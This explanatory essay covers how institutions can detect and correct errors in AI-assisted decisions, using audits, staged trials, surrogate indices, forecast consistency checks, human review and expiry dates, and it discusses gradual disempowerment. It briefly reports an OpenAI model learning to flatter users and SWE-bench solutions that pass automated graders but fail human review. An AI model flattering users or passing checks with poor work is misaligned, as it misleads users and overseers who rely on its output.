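### Could AI find the errors itself?

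If thousands of lives depended on a game of chess, it would be irresponsible not to consult a computer. AI may eventually be that good at other important decisions. It would then prevent many errors before anyone outside had to find them, so a lack of outside signals would matter much less. AI could also check old decisions for mistakes. For example, a model could probably have found within minutes that the pass-through figure in the US tariff formula didn't match the study the government cited.

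This is a good objection when evidence of an error already exists and nobody has had time to look at it. But faster detection would have made little difference to the US tariff mistake or to Robodebt. The US government ignored the economists who found the tariff mistake, and Robodebt went ahead despite early legal warnings.

AI also can't get information from events that haven't happened. No analysis of yearly totals will quickly reveal two extra collisions a year at railway crossings, though AI might find earlier evidence by searching camera footage for near misses.

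The chess comparison is also favourable to AI, because every game ends with a clear result and chess programs can learn from millions of games. Good AI advice on unprecedented situations will probably come much later. Before then, there could be a difficult period in which AI changes the world quickly and creates many such situations but isn't yet much help with them. With little feedback, people might not know when that period had ended, so they could ignore good advice for years or start following AI's advice before it was good.

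### Whether AI can do without real-world signals

Reed makes almost the opposite objection, that AI can't become good at most tasks without practice, and that practice requires contact with the real world. The internet is full of writing about how to negotiate or run a company, but has few step-by-step records of people doing it. He compares learning from such material to learning chess from the commentary instead of the games.

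Reed doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because developers would need to know what success looks like before they could simulate it. Much of the relevant information, such as what customers will want, doesn't exist until people choose. So he expects AI to improve at most tasks only as businesses put it to use, which would expose its mistakes to customers and markets. He admits part of his argument is a guess.

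If Reed is right, AI will remain mediocre at decisions without feedback. Institutions would be safe only if they noticed this and didn't use AI for those decisions. He reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. If a model can look that much better than it is in programming, where feedback is plentiful, it could produce convincing but poor policy advice for a long time before anyone found out.

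The signals AI gets from wide use also mostly concern what customers and voters can see. In Healy and Malhotra's study, voters rewarded presidents for disaster relief but not for preparedness. A model trained on public approval might well recommend too little spending on flood defences, much as OpenAI's model learned to flatter its users.

### Slow institutions

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think it will change society only as fast as people and organisations adapt, which will be slower. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, consultations, sign-offs and audits will mostly stay in place for now, and there should be time to notice a shift and respond.

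An official can paste a question into a chatbot without waiting for formal procedures to change, which tends to happen slowly. Justin Fox did so for more than a thousand humanities grants within weeks of arriving at the agency. Catalini and colleagues cite work on "secret cyborgs", employees who do much of their work with AI and hide it from their managers. In an office full of them, people would use AI for much of their thinking, while the same people would still sign the same forms.

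The institutions that check decisions also adapt slowly. American federal courts, for example, can't add permanent judges on their own. If officials adopt AI faster than courts and auditors learn to deal with it, this slow adaptation makes the problem worse. Kapoor and colleagues partly anticipate this by arguing that existing institutions need serious reform. Their argument is a good reason to expect the shift to be gradual, but it doesn't suggest that no shift will happen.

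### What data would show a shift

None of these studies measured whether AI has moved decisions, or uncorrected errors, beyond the reach of outside signals. Wei, Catalini and colleagues, and Reed offer arguments and theory. Vafa and colleagues and Kim and colleagues mostly used questions with known answers. Famous failures such as Robodebt can't answer the question either, because an outside signal did reach them.

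A direct test would start with a random sample of an institution's decisions from before and after it adopted AI. For each decision, researchers would record whether it involved AI, who outside the institution could have noticed a mistake, and how soon. Experts who didn't know which decisions involved AI would look for substantive errors. Comparing offices that adopted AI at different times would help separate the effects of AI from those of staff cuts or a change of government.

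The most important figure would be the number of substantive errors each year that no outsider could have noticed. If that number rose faster in the offices that adopted AI first, that would be good evidence for the harmful version of the claim. If it fell while the share rose, the claim about shares would be true, but AI would have made things better.

Even this test would be weak for decisions with very slow results. Experts can judge whether a forty-year forecast made good use of the evidence at the time, but not whether it was right. The researchers would also need to know where officials had used AI. That will be difficult at agencies such as the US Department of Transportation, which deletes most prompts after seven days.

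A cheaper approach would be to conduct an audit like the one of Los Angeles default judgments every year, counting visible faults and substantive errors separately. If visible faults became rare while substantive errors stayed as common, AI would probably be removing the clues that help people notice errors faster than it was removing the errors themselves.

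## Correcting errors when no outside signal arrives

When nobody outside is likely to notice a mistake, an institution has to look for it. It can check a random sample of its decisions, run experiments, predict late results from early ones, or test its forecasts against each other. It can also set expiry dates for decisions and have people review AI's work. All of these methods work poorly for decisions that nobody can undo.

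### Random audits

A random audit finds errors whether or not anyone complains about them, so it avoids the one-sided feedback that appeals give. How many decisions to review depends on how precise the answer needs to be. Suppose an agency thinks about 5 per cent of its decisions are wrong and wants to know the true rate to within 2 percentage points. If p is the error rate and n is the number of decisions reviewed, the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result, is

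√(p × (1 − p) / n)

By convention the margin is two standard errors, so

2 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / n) = 0.02

n = 475

Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take four times as many reviews, or 1,900. Rare errors require even more: measuring a rate of 0.5 per cent to within 0.2 points takes about 5,000 reviews.

If the agency makes 12,000 decisions a year, about 600 are wrong, and an audit of 475 will find only about 24 of them, so it is a poor way to correct individual errors. The audit is useful when those 24 share a cause that the agency can remove from every case, such as Robodebt's income averaging.

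Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they miss a fifth of the wrong decisions and wrongly object to 3 per cent of the right ones. The audit will then report an error rate of

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 6.9%

and about two in five of the decisions it condemns will have been right. A larger sample would only give the same wrong answer more precisely. Having two people review each file separately reveals where they disagree, but not the mistakes they share.

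### Introducing a change in stages

An audit rarely shows what would have happened if the agency had decided differently. To find out, the agency needs a comparison. It can introduce a new policy first in randomly chosen offices and compare their results with those of the remaining offices. It can then extend the policy to more offices, or stop if the first ones do badly. This fits Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes small and easy to undo.

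A fair comparison is little use when the events are too rare. Take the rule that lets trucks cross some railway lines without stopping, and suppose the government had applied it to a random half of the crossings. With 20 serious collisions a year in total, the old rule's half would have about 10. If the new rule raises the risk by 10 per cent, the other half would have 11. After n years the expected difference is n collisions, and its standard deviation is √(21n), so the difference stands out when

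n = 2√(21n)

n = 84

The experiment would take 84 years, compared with 20 when statisticians already know the old rate exactly. It removes the confusion caused by traffic growth and better brakes, but the accident counts in both halves now vary by chance. With 2,000 accidents a year instead of 20, the wait would be about ten months.

Some decisions also can't be split. A country has one central bank interest rate, and it either signs a treaty or doesn't. Where a split is possible, people may resent losing a benefit because of a lottery. The comparison also ends once every office has the new policy, which is a problem if the main effects take ten years to appear.

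### Predicting late results from early ones

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate late effects early. The method needs data from an experiment that has produced only early results, and data on people outside the experiment whose early and late results are both known.

Suppose a school district tries smaller classes and wants to know the effect on graduation years later. From older records, it works out how well test scores predict graduation. Say each extra point in maths goes with a 0.5-point rise in the graduation rate, and each extra point in reading with 0.25. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the predicted effect on graduation is

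4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.5 percentage points

The predicted late result, which combines all the early ones, is the surrogate index.

The method depends on the surrogacy assumption, which is that the policy affects the late result only through the early results in the index. If smaller classes also make children more confident, and confidence helps them graduate without raising their test scores, the estimate will be too low. The method also assumes that early results predict late ones equally well in both sets of data, and that the people who got the policy resemble those who didn't. The last assumption holds if the district chose them at random.

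Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 in a comparison group. Over nine years, GAIN raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's later results and tried to predict them from its early ones, using the records of 13,725 people in three other places.

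| Quarters of early results | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After a year and a half, the index was close to the true figure. Anyone who assumed that the effect so far would last would have overstated it by more than 80 per cent, because GAIN's effect was large at first and then faded.

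The result is impressive, but an official in 1990 could not have known that six quarters of data were enough. With two quarters, the index estimated an effect of 3.3 points, about half the true effect. The surrogacy assumption also cannot be tested until the later results are in. When Athey and colleagues tested it with hindsight, it held reasonably well from about the fifth quarter. The assumption that Riverside resembled the other places failed its test, though the discrepancy was small. Without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of data are consistent with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

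They suggest building a public library of indices that have worked for particular kinds of programme. Companies have started collecting similar evidence. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from the index after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), which covers experiments at Netflix, concludes that the gain from running more tests for less time each probably outweighs the loss of reliability.

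An early result can be the opposite of the final one. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that makes loyal subscribers use a service much more and wavering ones use it slightly less. Average use rises, but the company loses subscribers because the wavering ones cancel. OpenAI was similarly misled when it relied on users' thumbs-up ratings.

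The index also needs past cases whose long-term results are known, which are plentiful for job training but don't exist for burying nuclear waste for ten thousand years.

### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

A forecast that can't be checked against the outcome for decades can still contradict another forecast from the same source. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses such contradictions to test AI models. Suppose a model gives a 50 per cent chance that a flood wall will fail by 2080 and, asked separately, a 60 per cent chance that it won't. If the model had to buy bets at those prices, someone could sell it one bet on each outcome, each paying £1 if correct, for £1.10 in total. Exactly one bet would pay out, so the seller would make 10p whatever happened to the wall. The paper measures inconsistency by the size of this guaranteed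 profit, using a more elaborate betting rule.

They ran ten such checks on questions whose answers were already known, to see whether inconsistent models were also less accurate. The best check compared the chance of two events both happening with the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Its correlation with forecasting error was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions drawn from the news. The correlations for the simple yes-or-no check were 0.60 and −0.36, so on news questions the less consistent models were, if anything, more accurate.

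Consistency and accuracy are linked partly because better models are better at both. A model that answers 50 per cent to every question passes several of the consistency checks, but its forecasts are useless. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

Newer work is more encouraging. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) finds that AI forecasters still commonly break basic rules of probability when asked related questions one at a time. But its method, which reconciles the forecasts using the model's reasoning as well as its numbers, improved both consistency and accuracy. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models and found two that were consistent to within about 2 percentage points on average, and three with persistent inconsistencies. An agency could already run such checks on a model it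 uses for long-range forecasts. A failure would show that at least one forecast is wrong, though not which one. A pass would be only weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for careful answers to questions that may never resolve. Two groups work separately, and each forecaster's score depends on how closely she predicts the other group's median answer. If she expects that group to be careful and well informed, her best strategy is to work out what the evidence supports. The economist Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed the method in 2021 and tested it on questions whose answers could be checked. Forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those scored against the correct answers.

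The method cannot detect an error that both groups share. In the 1930s, two panels of experts on lead would probably have agreed on the same wrong safety threshold and received excellent scores. The method also penalises forecasters who know better. A forecaster who has good reason to think a risk is 20 per cent but expects the other group to say 3 per cent will score higher by saying 3 per cent.

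### People checking AI's work

The most common remedy is to have a person review what the AI produces. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion and 7 ask for "meaningful" human input. Nearly all the evidence he reviewed suggests that people can't do what these policies expect.

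People tend to defer to automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were right. Other people often overrule algorithms but do it badly. American judges frequently detain defendants whom an algorithm would release, and are often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white ones with the same score.

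The evidence on judges is harder to interpret than that on police, because feedback on detention is one-sided. Green also mentions an exception, child-protection staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But his general conclusion is well supported, at least for the older systems these studies covered.

Studies since 2025 suggest that modern AI has not removed the problem. In a trial in Pakistan, doctors trained in using AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a chatbot. Those given advice with deliberate errors scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those given sound advice. At four Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics began using AI for some patients, and in 22 per cent afterwards. That study had no randomised comparison, so something else may explain the fall.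 Reviewers may do better when AI helps them find evidence, as it did with the Los Angeles default judgments, than when it gives them a conclusion.

An institution can measure how good its own reviewers are by planting errors. Suppose it hides 20 in a batch of 400 files, and a reviewer catches 8 of them, or 40 per cent. She also finds 12 genuine errors. If those were as hard to spot as the planted ones, the batch contained about

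12 / 0.4 = 30

genuine errors, and 18 got past her. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of luggage. Planting errors is harder in policy work, because the people who plant them can only use kinds of error they have thought of.

Green wants agencies to prove in writing that human review works, and then get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. Requiring written proof would have exposed many weak review arrangements. Public approval is a less reassuring check, since most respondents supported the aims of standardising England's exam grades four months before the protests.

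### Expiry dates

A law or policy with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it, so its supporters have to make their case again. For example, 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them for a few months, then made 14 permanent and gave the other two new expiry dates.

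One of those two allowed the government to demand business records. Congress renewed it several times with few changes. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. When it next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

The expiry date had forced a vote each time, but most members of Congress had little new evidence until Snowden provided it. This is only one law, but it suggests that an expiry date needs an audit or experiment with results available before the vote. Renewal also takes time. An agency that had to reconsider 1,000 AI-drafted rules every five years would average 200 a year, and might well ask AI to write the case for renewing them.

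### Decisions that allow no second attempt

All these methods assume that an institution will still be able to act on what it learns. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this assumption fails for a disaster that would wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by suffering many of them, but with an existential disaster, he wrote, there is "no opportunity to learn from errors." Societies therefore have to identify such threats in advance and pay to prevent them, even though their laws and habits developed in response to smaller dangers.

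His first example of a man-made existential risk is the first atomic bomb test. Some scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but they couldn't run a trial to find out, so they had to rely on calculation.

The argument is sound for the final disaster but not for every step towards it. A laboratory that handles dangerous viruses can learn from a torn glove, and armies have learned from false alarms about nuclear attacks. Such near misses show how often the early safeguards fail, but they provide less evidence about the last safeguard, which has never failed. AI developers have the same difficulty when they judge a very capable model from tests on weaker ones.

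### If institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how outside signals could lose their force without any sudden disaster. People influence governments and markets openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. For more than a century, about 60 per cent of US output has gone to paying for labour.

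If AI does most of the work, people have less influence over employers and governments. A strike by people whose jobs AI can do costs an employer little. A government funded by taxes on AI companies loses less when its citizens are poor or badly educated, and one with automated police has no officers who might refuse an order. Each change makes the others harder to resist, since companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human control, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

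Pupils' protests in England in 2020 worked because ministers feared losing the votes of the pupils' parents. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, ministers would have less reason to listen to pupils who protested just as loudly about an equally obvious mistake.

Their closest real example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil money instead of taxing its people and tends to be less responsive to them. But Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, probably because it was one before it found oil. Today's democracies would start with the same advantage, though Norway still needs its people to work and serve in its army.

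*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, gives the main economic reply. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. They could have AI invest for them, and governments could tax AI's earnings. Most people might lose influence, but a small group would gain it, and the leaders of powerful states and AI companies would have the motive and the advice to keep control. On this view, concentrated power or AI that doesn't do what people want is a greater danger than the disempowerment of everyone.

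*Also very rough response*, a reply from the other side, points out that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but in an economy without human jobs she could not. It also notes that someone can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. A commenter objects that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I lost a war with Parliament and was executed.

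Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader version of that objection, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out the conflict and organised resistance that major technologies have usually provoked. He is right that a society is unlikely to become powerless without resisting. But Kulveit and colleagues consider protest and argue that AI surveillance could let governments stop it before it had any effect. So they disagree mostly about whether people would resist while they still had the power to win.

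That makes timing important. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work until later, because a gradual problem will be easier to understand once it has begun. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and says governments must pass it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. One drawback is that a state that lived on such a tax would itself resemble a rentier state. But there is a strong case for acting early on anything that depends on voters' consent, such as legal limits on automated policing. A fall in labour's share of income or of tax revenue would be an early warning that anyone could measure.

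### The cost of waiting

If a mistake might be permanent, it is tempting to wait for more evidence. But waiting is also a decision, and it can be the wrong one. Suppose a new vaccine would save 10,000 lives a year but has a 2 per cent chance of a hidden defect that would kill a million people. A year of further tests would cut that chance to 0.5 per cent. The tests would prevent an average of

(0.02 − 0.005) × 1,000,000 = 15,000 deaths

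at a cost of about 10,000, so they are worth doing. A second year of tests could prevent at most 5,000 more and would cost another 10,000.

Errors of delay are also harder to see. If the vaccine kills people, their families will demand an inquiry, but if it comes a year late, nobody can say which of that year's deaths it would have prevented. Each year of delay to the US rule on automatic brakes for heavy trucks will eventually lead to more deaths too, but the delay has not drawn mass protests.

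When human extinction is a possible outcome, almost any delay that reduces the risk looks worthwhile. An essay published by IEET, a technology think tank, criticizes Bostrom for treating radical change as a threat to contain and neglecting the opportunities it might create. His definition of existential risk partly addresses this criticism, because it also covers futures in which humanity survives but never develops further. Permanently banning a technology that humanity needed could lead to such a future. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that refusing to let AI make important decisions could be "a grave mistake" if AI became both more competent than people and reliably on their side.

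Waiting is useful only if someone learns something in the meantime. A five-year pause may be worthwhile if researchers find a better safety test, but if it produces no new evidence, the same decision remains at the end.

Institutions can sometimes act on a decision and still be able to reverse it. French law requires that nuclear waste in a deep burial site remain retrievable for at least a century before anyone permanently seals the site. An AI developer can withdraw a model that it runs only on its own servers, as OpenAI did in April 2025, but not one that it has published for anyone to download.
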